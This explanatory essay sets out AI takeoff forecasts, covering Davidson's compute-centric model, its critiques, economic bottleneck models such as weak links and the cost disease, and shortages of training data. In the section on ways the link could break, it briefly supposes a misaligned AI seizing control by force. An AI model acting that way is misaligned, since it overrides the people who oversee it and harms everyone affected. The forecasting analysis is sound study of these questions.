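# Bottlenecks other than compute between early AI arrival and fast takeoff

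## How a compute requirement comes to set both arrival date and takeoff speed

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing a modest share of people's mental work to doing all of it. Forecasters disagree about when it will begin and how long it will last. One influential family of forecasts bases both estimates on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training compute is measured in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). In these forecasts, if advanced AI needs less training compute, it arrives sooner and takeoff is faster.

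Inputs other than compute could keep an early arrival from leading to a fast takeoff. Developers also need training data and time for experiments, and factories, regulators and employers affect how soon a capable system changes anything outside the laboratory. Any of these could become a bottleneck, meaning an input or step whose slow growth limits total output however fast the other inputs grow.

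The most detailed of the compute-based forecasts is *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It measures progress between two milestones. The first is 20%-AI, which could readily perform 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from doing them in 2020. The second is 100%-AI, which could readily perform all of them. A cognitive task is anything the brain does or that someone could do remotely, including the looking, listening and deciding what to do next in a plumber's job. Davidson concedes that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach a 5% milestone, and by 50% the economy might already have been transformed. If firms used 20%-AI wherever it was profitable, it would add roughly $10 trillion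 a year to world output.

Davidson forecasts capability takeoff, the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, regardless of what firms and governments do with the systems. Impact takeoff is the time it takes for AI's effect on the economy, or on another domain, to grow from modest to dominant.

### The model step by step

The starting point is the compute requirement, which is the training compute that would have been enough to build 100%-AI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median was 1e36 FLOP, about 300 billion times the largest training run of mid-2022. He took the distribution from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated the requirement by comparison with the human brain and other biological systems. He then shifted it up by a factor of ten because 100%-AI is a harder target than Cotra's.

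Developers do not have to reach this figure with chips alone, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. The relevant quantity is therefore effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which a weaker AI needs 1e30 FLOP and 100%-AI needs 1e36, a gap of six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Spending grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year and the other two factors at 40% each. Effective compute therefore grows at 110% a year, or about half an order of magnitude, and developers cross the gap in 13 years.

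The full model replaces these fixed rates with a small simulated economy. "Wake-up" occurs when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks and investors grasp what is at stake. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, while total spending on chips doubles about every three years. Davidson estimated the returns to research from historical data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

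As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the tasks in AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, and this speeds up further progress. If AI did half of those tasks, researchers could concentrate on the other half and annual progress would at least double. Any further increase would depend on how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. In the model, AI also raises economic output, which enlarges training budgets.

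Davidson's best guess for the gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI was four orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes eight years in a toy calculation without any help from AI, and about twelve with a more careful treatment of human investment. Adding AI's contribution to research and growth cuts that to about five. The median across 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn from ranges was about three years, partly because the sampled gaps were narrower and partly because some runs made AI R&D easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* simplify the reasoning to dividing the size of the gap by the speed of crossing it. A gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude, crossed at 1.3 a year, takes about three years. The aggressive case (a gap of one, crossed at two a year) takes six months, and the conservative case (a gap of eight,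 crossed at half an order a year) takes sixteen years.

### Why a low requirement shortens takeoff

A low compute requirement makes 100%-AI arrive earlier because training runs reach the threshold sooner. Its effect on takeoff speed is less obvious, and Davidson gives two reasons for it.

The compute requirement for 100%-AI limits the gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI. 20%-AI lies between today's systems and 100%-AI, so if 100%-AI needs only a little more compute than today's systems, the gap must be small. Davidson judged that a training run of 1e27 effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest at the time, would still fall short of 20%-AI. The gap can therefore be at most nine orders of magnitude if 100%-AI requires 1e36 effective FLOP, and at most four if it requires 1e31.

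Below the cap, the size of the gap is largely guesswork. GPT-3 took about 300 times more training compute than GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more such steps might take AI from 20% of tasks to 100%, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. The correlation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests only one or two, but that estimate treats intelligence as a single scale and ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. If the last tasks need training on projects that run for months, while the first 20% need only seconds of thought per example, the gap is more than five. Davidson settled on four and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

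A low compute requirement also lets developers cross the gap faster. The quickest way to enlarge a training run is to give it a bigger share of existing chips. If 100%-AI needs little compute, that share is still small when takeoff begins, so developers can raise it tenfold or more within a few years without waiting for new factories. In the toy calculation, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross, but a gap of two takes only two or three years, because the larger share of chips covers half of the smaller gap.

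The table gives the simulation results for each of the two requirements, along with Davidson's personal probabilities, which adjust for what the model omits. All the takeoff figures assume that 100%-AI arrives by 2100.

| Davidson's 2023 estimates | Median requirement 1e36 FLOP | Median requirement about 1e31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated median year of full automation | 2043 | 2034 |
| Simulated capability takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
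| Simulated capability takeoff, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |
| Personal probability of takeoff under 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
| Personal probability of takeoff under 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
| Personal probability of takeoff under 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

Lowering the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the arrival date forward by almost a decade and shortens the median takeoff by a little over a year. If takeoff is measured by AI R&D tasks instead of tasks in the whole economy, the simulated median falls even less, from 4.3 years to 3.7. Davidson described his own probabilities as in flux and not robust, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

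The relation may also weaken when the compute requirement is very low. Training a system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so whoever can train 100%-AI can usually run a great many copies. Astral Codex Ten relays an example from Davidson in which a developer spends four months on a 1e32 FLOP training run, then uses a tenth of that computing power for research. The developer could run 100 million copies, each as productive as a human researcher. A 1e28 FLOP run would allow only 10,000 copies if each took as much compute to run. Davidson therefore warns that with a requirement below 1e28 FLOP, there might be too few AI researchers to accelerate progress much.

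### How the numbers have moved since 2023

The inputs have grown much faster than the model assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the old assumptions with figures from the research group Epoch AI, which show training compute growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, or 10.7-fold combined. Cotra and Davidson came close on willingness to spend and the price of compute, but a large part of the error was in algorithms. Davidson had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two and a half years, or grow about 1.3-fold a year, and had called that assumption conservative.

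*Takeoff speeds update*, written after extensive discussion with Davidson, reran the model with newer data. It raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. It also re-estimated the compute requirement from what AI could already do. If systems of late 2024, at about 1e27 effective FLOP, could automate around 2.5% of AI R&D, the model's curve puts full automation near 2e32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below the old median. Faster input growth alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together they gave late 2028, with a mean across scenarios of about 2030. The run-up to full automation shrank from four years to two or three. The 2.5% figure is the weakest part of the estimate because it rests on a handful of benchmarks and interviews. According to the update, a true value of 0.25% or 15% would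 shift the results substantially.

Later forecasters have kept the feedback loop but changed how they set the requirement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) drops the comparison with the brain and extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. It reports that Davidson's model with current data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its own dates earlier again, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's whole programming staff going from late 2029 to mid-2028. Davidson's later work with Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, covers the next stage, modeling how far AI progress could run once AI R&D is fully automated.

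### The opposite relation, and a critique of the model

The model also implies that if the difficulty of 100%-AI stays fixed, a slower takeoff means 100%-AI arrives earlier. Suppose 100%-AI needs 1e36 FLOP. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, 20%-AI needs 1e32. With a gap of seven, it needs only 1e29, so it appears years earlier, attracts money, and helps with research for longer. Takeoff then takes more time because it starts so much sooner, but 100%-AI still arrives earlier than it would with the smaller gap. Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years by narrowing the gap delayed 100%-AI by about three years.

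A forecaster who learns that 100%-AI is easier than expected should expect both an earlier arrival date and a faster takeoff. If only useful but limited AI turns out to be easier than expected, and 100%-AI is no nearer, the forecaster should expect an earlier arrival date but a slower takeoff.

A critic who read the model's code found that part of the second relation comes from a programming convenience. The user chooses the requirement for 100% automation and the gap *G* down to 20% automation, and a fixed formula fills in everything else. If 20% automation needs *R* FLOP, the formula sets the requirement for 5% automation at *R* divided by *G* to the power 2.5/7, so a wider gap lowers the requirement for the easiest tasks. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP and leaves the 20% requirement unchanged. The formula then cuts the 5% requirement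 about twelvefold, and wake-up arrives roughly two and a half years sooner, although harder final tasks are no reason to expect easier early ones. When the critic rewrote the formula to keep early milestones fixed, takeoff in this scenario lasted about 11 years instead of 8.6.

Davidson, who commented on the critique before publication, offered a partial defence, arguing that if tasks are bunched together in difficulty above the 20% mark, we should expect them to be bunched below it too. That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't apply when something specific, such as a shortage of training data, makes only the later tasks hard. He had also written in his report that he expected the real curve to differ from the one in the code. *Takeoff speeds update* tried a smoother curve and found little effect on the date of full automation, so the flaw probably matters more for the timing of early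 milestones and for end-loaded scenarios than for the headline forecast.

The critic's broader objection, that whatever slows takeoff in the real world may also slow research, is harder to answer. In the model, slower takeoff means earlier arrival because a user can widen the gap and leave every other setting alone. The critic widened the gap, but also made AI labour a poorer substitute for the remaining human labour in research and removed the option to compensate for a smaller training run with longer thinking time. With the same compute requirement, takeoff became slower and 100%-AI arrived later.

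The objection also applies to Davidson's claim that takeoff is unlikely to last more than ten years unless 100%-AI is very hard to develop, which in the model means that it requires about 1e38 FLOP or more. The critic describes a scenario in which AI learns the easy tasks quickly, good data for the rest is scarce, disappointed investors reduce their funding, and takeoff is slow even though the compute requirement is not high. The model has no variable for data, so its results are not evidence against this scenario. Kannegieter published a separate review, at Davidson's encouragement, with five arguments for later dates.

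### What has to hold for compute to carry the whole story

Davidson acknowledges that his model treats algorithms and compute as the inputs to AI and leaves out data and training environments. In effect, the model assumes that these keep pace. When he wrote, compute and algorithms had long records of steady doubling, but the stock of high-quality data did not. He notes that takeoff could be slower or faster depending on how quickly developers can add to that stock. The newer models have the same gap. The AI Futures Project model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and one of its two forecasters moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 partly because data might turn out scarcer than the model assumes.

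The forecast also depends on the word "readily". An AI system can readily perform a task if firms would profit from adapting their workflows to it and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, even if no firm has done so yet. This definition excludes systems that would need several years of reorganisation before they were useful, which affects the forecast because partial automation is difficult. The tasks in a job depend on one another, so an AI that can do a fifth of all work after a year's preparation may already be close to one that can do everything. Davidson counts this as a reason to expect a narrow gap and a fast capability takeoff. The same difficulty would slow the adoption of AI by real firms.

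The model also assumes no delay between developing an AI system and using it, so its feedback loop relies on AI developers putting each new system to work on the next one almost at once. Davidson thinks this assumption is roughly right for AI R&D and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers, but wrong for much of the rest of the economy. *Takeoff speeds update* points out that if laboratories took a year or more to integrate each generation of AI, the loop would run more slowly and capability takeoff would take longer.

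Davidson used his own judgment to correct for these gaps. He lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general to account for lags in deployment and tasks such as gathering data. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, in case capabilities jump. His median stayed at three years, while his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years in the simulation to 20. Nothing in the model supports the 30% figure, so evidence about particular bottlenecks could change it substantially.

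### Two ways the link could break

Bottlenecks could prevent early arrival from leading to fast takeoff in two ways. One is by slowing capability takeoff itself. Developers might reach 20%-AI early and with little compute, then stall on the remaining tasks because they lack data, must wait for experiments, or still depend on work that AI cannot do. More compute would then do little to improve even the best systems in the laboratory.

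In the other case, capabilities improve quickly but their impact lags. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a fast capability takeoff whose effects spread over many decades because regulations, safety concerns and other obstacles ease only gradually. The need for physical inputs can also limit impact. If building a house still takes materials and machinery, ten times as many AI workers might raise output by much less than double. Davidson expected deployment to take several times longer than capability takeoff. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals or law firms is relevant to this second case, but it is weak evidence of how fast the underlying systems improve.

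AI's impact can also grow faster than its capabilities. If more advanced systems face shorter delays, uses that were blocked for years may open up in a short time. Davidson's extreme example is an economy in which regulation stops almost all use of AI until a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with those of its developers, seizes control by force. In a milder case, laboratories might keep their best AI for their own research while that research is going well, and start selling it only when progress slows.

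The two cases can also overlap. In the model, growth in the wider economy helps pay for larger training runs, so weak adoption would eventually slow capability progress too, unless investors kept funding those runs before seeing results. AI R&D is the most important exception, because a laboratory can use its own AI to speed up its progress without waiting for outside adoption.

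## How one slow input limits the output of fast ones

How tightly a bottleneck limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), a number for how easily one input can replace another. Economists put it into the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With two inputs, the function is

Y = [a × X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two inputs, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1 for the importance of the first. When one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other, firms cut its relative use by about σ%. At σ = 0, the inputs must be combined in fixed proportions. A bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, for example, so spare wheels don't add to output. At a very high σ, the inputs are interchangeable, like two brands of petrol.

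When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term for an input shrinks towards zero as that input becomes very abundant. Output then approaches a ceiling that depends only on the scarce input. When σ is above 1, output can grow without limit even if one input never grows.

If the two inputs have equal weights and σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the function simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂). With both inputs at 1, output is 1. If X₁ rises to 100 while X₂ stays at 1, output is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. A hundredfold increase in one input therefore less than doubles output, and a millionfold increase would leave it just below 2.

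The result changes a great deal with σ:

| σ | Output when one input rises from 1 to 100 | Output as that input grows without limit | Slow input's share of spending when the other is at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 | 76% |
| 1 | 10 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | no limit | 9% |

When σ is low, most of the gain in output comes early. With σ at 0.3, tripling the fast input raises output to 1.30, and the rest of the hundredfold increase adds only 0.05.

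For steps that must follow one another in time, as in drug development, the counterpart is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on steps AI can accelerate, and *k* is how many times faster those steps become.

### Weak links and the cost disease

When σ is below 1, economists call each essential task a weak link. The idea goes back to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, named after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the example of a product that depends on 20 links. Making 17 of them infinitely strong may do little for the product, because the other three still limit it. Resources can also be weak links. In the Conversable Economist post *Growth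 effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* points out that AI will not create more land.

A slow input also takes a growing share of spending. The economist William Baumol described this mechanism, now known as the cost disease, in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. Factories have become far more productive and pay far higher wages, so orchestras have to pay musicians more or lose them to other work. Concert prices therefore rise relative to those of manufactured goods. If buyers can't easily substitute goods for concerts, they cut back on concerts proportionally less than the price rises, and concerts take a larger share of their budgets.

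The slow input starts with half of all spending, but at σ = 0.5 its share reaches 99% once the fast input has grown a hundredfold (last column of the table). Growth in total output is roughly an average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. As the slow input's share rises, total growth falls towards that input's own rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this to AI and suggested that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may be what constrains growth.

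Computers provide some evidence that the mechanism is real. In the US private business sector, information technology's share of income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to about 3.0%, although computing power kept getting cheaper and more abundant. A σ below 1 would produce such a fall. But for most of that period computers still needed people to decide what to compute, and a technology that could also make those decisions might keep a larger share. The rise in the 1990s shows that a technology's share can grow for a while if firms find new uses for it faster than its price falls.

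### A model of automation since 1950

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a weak-link model to US data and uses it to project how AI might affect growth. Output in the model requires a fixed set of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Within each task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so firms automate the task once machines become good enough, relative to their cost, to do it more cheaply than workers.

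At the moment of replacement the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti write growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) as

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

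The baseline consists of human improvement plus all other sources of productivity growth. If firms stopped automating new tasks, existing machines would keep improving, but the cost disease would shrink their share of income, and their contribution to growth would fade away. To keep growing, the economy has to keep automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped doing so in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

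No statistical agency records which tasks machines have taken over, so the two economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by various dates. The estimated share of automated tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Together with official data on output, wages and capital, these estimates imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

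Jones and Tonetti call this measurement heroic. When they halved the automation rate, the estimated gap between machines and people fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The account of how much automation contributed to past growth depends on ChatGPT's estimates, but the claim that weak links exist does not.

Better support for a low σ comes from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which are nearly always below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey that argues for a mean of 0.3, and recent papers with values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms changing which tasks they automate, so the elasticity between fixed tasks should be even lower, though the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 still matters.

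### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to ask what would happen if machines could do some set of tasks in unlimited quantities, with no change in the rest of the economy. If those tasks account for a share *s* of spending today, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 0.5, unlimited software would therefore raise GDP by about 2%, the figure Jones uses in his talk. At the paper's value of 0.3, the gain would be less than 1%.

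The exercise for cognitive work in general is more relevant to AI takeoff. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this, a third of GDP, pays for tasks someone could do remotely at a computer. Unlimited output of all those tasks would raise GDP by a little under a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from an essay Jones published in the summer of 2026, in which AI takes over one half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2.

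These figures assume that displaced workers stay idle and that unlimited cognitive labour produces no new inventions, so they are not forecasts. If everyone who lost a desk job moved into the remaining manual and in-person work and did it as well as the people already there, output would rise by almost half instead of a fifth. This calculation keeps σ at 0.3 and assumes that cognitive labour, other labour and capital each receive a third of GDP. Retraining would take years, and many people could not make the move, but the example shows that the strength of a bottleneck depends partly on whether resources can move towards it. Davidson's model relies on the same effect when AI takes over part of AI R&D.

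### Why growth accelerates slowly

The full simulation adds invention. Part of output funds research, which produces ideas that make machines better. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. Because research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, automating production also automates research.

One of the model's two settings continues the historical pattern of the private business sector, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth.

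The other setting supposes that AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth begins at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite in the model around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. The setting is deliberately extreme, because growth starts at twice the US economy's long-run average. Even so, removing the weak links takes about 40 years.

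For each setting, Jones and Tonetti also modelled three ways automation could end. Under the historical setting, the result is an explosion if machines eventually do everything, near-stagnation if people always keep 3% of tasks, and steady acceleration if the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth figures would neither rule out an eventual explosion nor show that one was coming.

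Whether growth explodes in the model depends on the strength of the feedback from output to ideas and back to output, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). They approximate it from the data as

Φ ≈ [human improvement + x/(1−σ)] / growth of output

where *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. If Φ is above 1, each round of the loop is stronger than the last and growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate. With people improving by 0.5% a year, output growing by 3% and σ at 0.3, the historical automation rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of almost exactly 1. The computer industry's rate of about 4% gives a Φ of about 2.

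The historical setting is therefore very close to the threshold. On these numbers, an automation rate of 1.75% a year would cross it, as would a σ of 0.5 with the automation rate unchanged. In the full calibration, Φ is 0.95 and growth eventually settles at 19% a year, but the economy takes generations to get there. The model's prediction of slow growth over the next 50 years is thus much more robust than its predictions about the distant future.

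### How the numbers changed in 2026

The figures above come from version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026 and marked as preliminary. Jones's Stanford homepage lists a version 0.5 from May. In newer results on slides that Jones presented on 1 May, the growth rates marked along the curve for the case in which AI continues the past rose only slightly, from 2.2%, 2.5% and 2.9% to 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0%.

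The fast case changed more. Jones now calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and the marked growth rates rose from 4.2%, 6.1% and 9.6% to 4.7%, 7.3% and 13.0%. At the last marked point on the income curve, people are 23.5 times richer than under constant growth, up from 7.4 times in March. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to the newer version, dates the 13% growth to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2. A lower σ alone should slow growth, so other parts of the calibration presumably changed too. Such large revisions within five weeks are a reason to treat the fast case as an illustration of the mechanism and give its dates little weight.

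### Can AI remove the weak links?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. Many people who expect faster growth accept the arithmetic of the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function but dispute whether human labour will remain the scarce input.

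Bayesian Investor argues that it won't. Each past machine did a narrow job, so every new task needed its own invention, which left a long tail of hard tasks. Systems with general learning abilities can apply what they learn on one task to the next, and could automate those hard tasks much faster. Bayesian Investor points out that the data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from such systems, and expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

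Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they think people will still do for at least several decades, including looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. Its evidence is mostly about cognitive work, especially the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and it mostly just asserts that the trend extends to physical work. This is the weak point in the argument, because a model in which AI can do all cognitive tasks but few physical ones is close to the exercise in which GDP rises by less than half.

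The post also claims that σ no longer matters once human labour is not the weak link. This is true only of the σ between human and machine tasks. Other limits such as energy would remain, as the post acknowledges, and each has its own elasticity. In an economy run entirely by robots, a hundred times as many robots could still produce only twice as much if the electricity supply stayed the same.

### Does the historical σ apply?

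Past estimates of σ describe machines that could do only some tasks. If AI and robots could do every task, the elasticity between capital and labour would no longer limit output, because firms could expand every task at once by building more machines. Production in Jones and Tonetti's model then depends on capital alone, and growth explodes. This can happen even if σ between tasks stays at 0.3, because it limits output only when some tasks grow more slowly than others.

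Output can explode only if machines can do every task. Suppose they could do 95% of tasks in unlimited amounts and none of the remaining 5%. At σ = 0.3, the formula gives an output 3.6 times as large if the people doing the last 5% carry on as before. If everyone else moved to those tasks and did them equally well, output would be about 70 times as large. Either way, growth would eventually fall back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Going from a modest economic effect to a 70-fold increase would still count as a dramatic impact takeoff.

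The CES function also assumes that σ stays constant however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes, which may not hold. Most estimates of σ come from modest changes in wages and machine prices. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour would be far outside that range, and firms might respond by redesigning products and processes to use less of whatever was scarce. The history of computers is a partial test, because computing power has grown many millionfold without ending the 2% trend in US growth. This supports a low σ for a technology that complements human judgement, but it doesn't show what happens when the technology supplies the judgement too.

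### The pace of automation

Even if σ and the remaining human share were known, the forecast would still depend on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Slides from a 2025 Hoover Institution event show this with a simple model of research. Automation adds θ/(1−σ) a year to effective research effort, where θ is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. A constant θ gives a constant boost, which is already part of today's growth because automation has been going on for decades. More automation at the same pace therefore need not raise growth. Growth rises only if AI increases θ, and it can explode if machines take over all research tasks.

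Jones and Tonetti list a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek among those that find explosive growth possible when AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. The approximation for Φ shows how this can happen despite bottlenecks. Even at σ = 0.3, the feedback is strong enough for an explosion if firms automate more than about 1.75% of remaining tasks a year, and faster automation brings the explosion sooner.

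Jones and Tonetti base both of their settings for this rate on past experience, one from the economy as a whole and the other from its fastest industry, rather than on what AI systems can do. At 1.7% a year, the remaining human tasks halve in about 41 years, and at 4% they halve in about 17. Davidson's median capability takeoff is far faster. To go from 20% of cognitive tasks to 99% in three years, AI would have to master more than three-quarters of the remaining tasks every year.

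The two sets of numbers measure different things, however, because Davidson counts a task once AI could readily perform it, while Jones and Tonetti count it when firms have handed it over. The slow growth Jones and Tonetti find is therefore evidence about impact takeoff, but it is little evidence about how quickly capabilities can improve. A three-year capability takeoff would be compatible with their historical setting if firms took decades to use what AI could do. If firms didn't take that long, it would be compatible with a faster pace than their computer setting.

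### When a bottleneck binds

How tightly a slow input limits output depends on how easily other inputs can replace it, its share of spending, and whether machines can eventually supply it too. The table shows how the first two factors interact. It gives the maximum output, as a multiple of the starting level, if every fast task became unlimited and the slow tasks stayed as they were.

| Slow tasks' share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
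|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 5 | 625 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |

At σ = 0.8 the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter for a takeoff lasting a few years. At σ = 0.3 even an input with a 5% share would stop output from quadrupling. An input that nothing can replace can therefore limit output severely even if its share is small today, especially as the cost disease will increase that share when everything else becomes cheap. But high prices attract money and effort to the scarce input, so a bottleneck can loosen over several years even when no substitute exists at first.

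Automating the slow share matters most over longer periods, because it can remove the ceiling on output that σ and spending shares would otherwise set. The effect on takeoff depends on how long that automation takes. An input that machines will need 30 years to supply can block a fast impact takeoff completely, while one they can supply in two years only delays it.

This limit applies to output that needs every link in the chain. Breaking something usually requires only one weak link, as Jones notes in a paper with the same title as his talk. An AI system with superhuman programming skills could help someone hack the financial system long before the economy had automated enough tasks for growth to speed up, so AI's harms could arrive before most of its economic benefits.

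## Training data and feedback for tasks that are hard to check

Three kinds of training data can run short, although compute-based forecasts assume that data keeps pace with chips and algorithms. Language models first learn from human-written text. They also learn from expert demonstrations (records of skilled people doing a task) and from feedback on whether their own attempts succeeded. In coding and mathematics, developers have largely found ways around the shortages of text and demonstrations. Feedback remains scarce wherever nobody can check an answer quickly and cheaply.

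### Human-written text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues projected in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index (about 250 billion) by the average amount of text on a page, which gave roughly 510 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. They adjusted this to about 300 trillion, assuming that only 10% to 40% of the text was good enough to use but that a model could usefully read the same text several times. The largest training sets then held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, a pace that reaches 300 trillion in about four years. If the stock of text grew by 20% a year instead of 10%, the extra text after a decade would cover only about one more year of rising demand.

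Whether text is already scarce depends on the quality developers will accept. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that there are only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and finds that training sets were already close to that limit. Some languages have far less text. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. Video could supply another 1,000 trillion tokens or more, but a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, and developers still need better ways to train models on it.

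The shortage has so far changed how developers improve their models, but the models are still improving. Bengio and colleagues write that gains increasingly come from post-training, the stage after a model has been trained on large amounts of text. Post-training needs much less data, but it has to be more specialised.

### Expert demonstrations

Demonstrations are expensive because skilled people have to produce them. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of real user behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complex task carried out across several software tools. At those prices, 10,000 records of user behaviour cost 10 to 30 million yuan. The data company Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full time.

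A large budget doesn't guarantee good data. 虎嗅网 describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. In that order, the first 5% of the work was careful and the rest was padding. Buyers now train models with and without a supplier's data, and blacklist the supplier if the data makes no difference.

Developers can also get more out of a small amount of expert time. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a project in which the data company Snorkel AI and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center classified patients by a tumour marker. Experts turned clinical guidelines into eight rules and refined them against 3,200 records they had labelled by hand. The resulting model was 93% accurate. The method worked because the experts could define a correct answer in advance.

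### How automatic checks replace both

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, needs far less human text and far fewer demonstrations when a computer can check the answers. A developer starts with problems that can be checked automatically. The check could be a suite of tests for a program, or Lean, a language in which software verifies every step of a proof, for a theorem. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning, and the check marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the steps that led to right answers and less likely to produce the others. The developer repeats the cycle with the improved model and harder problems.

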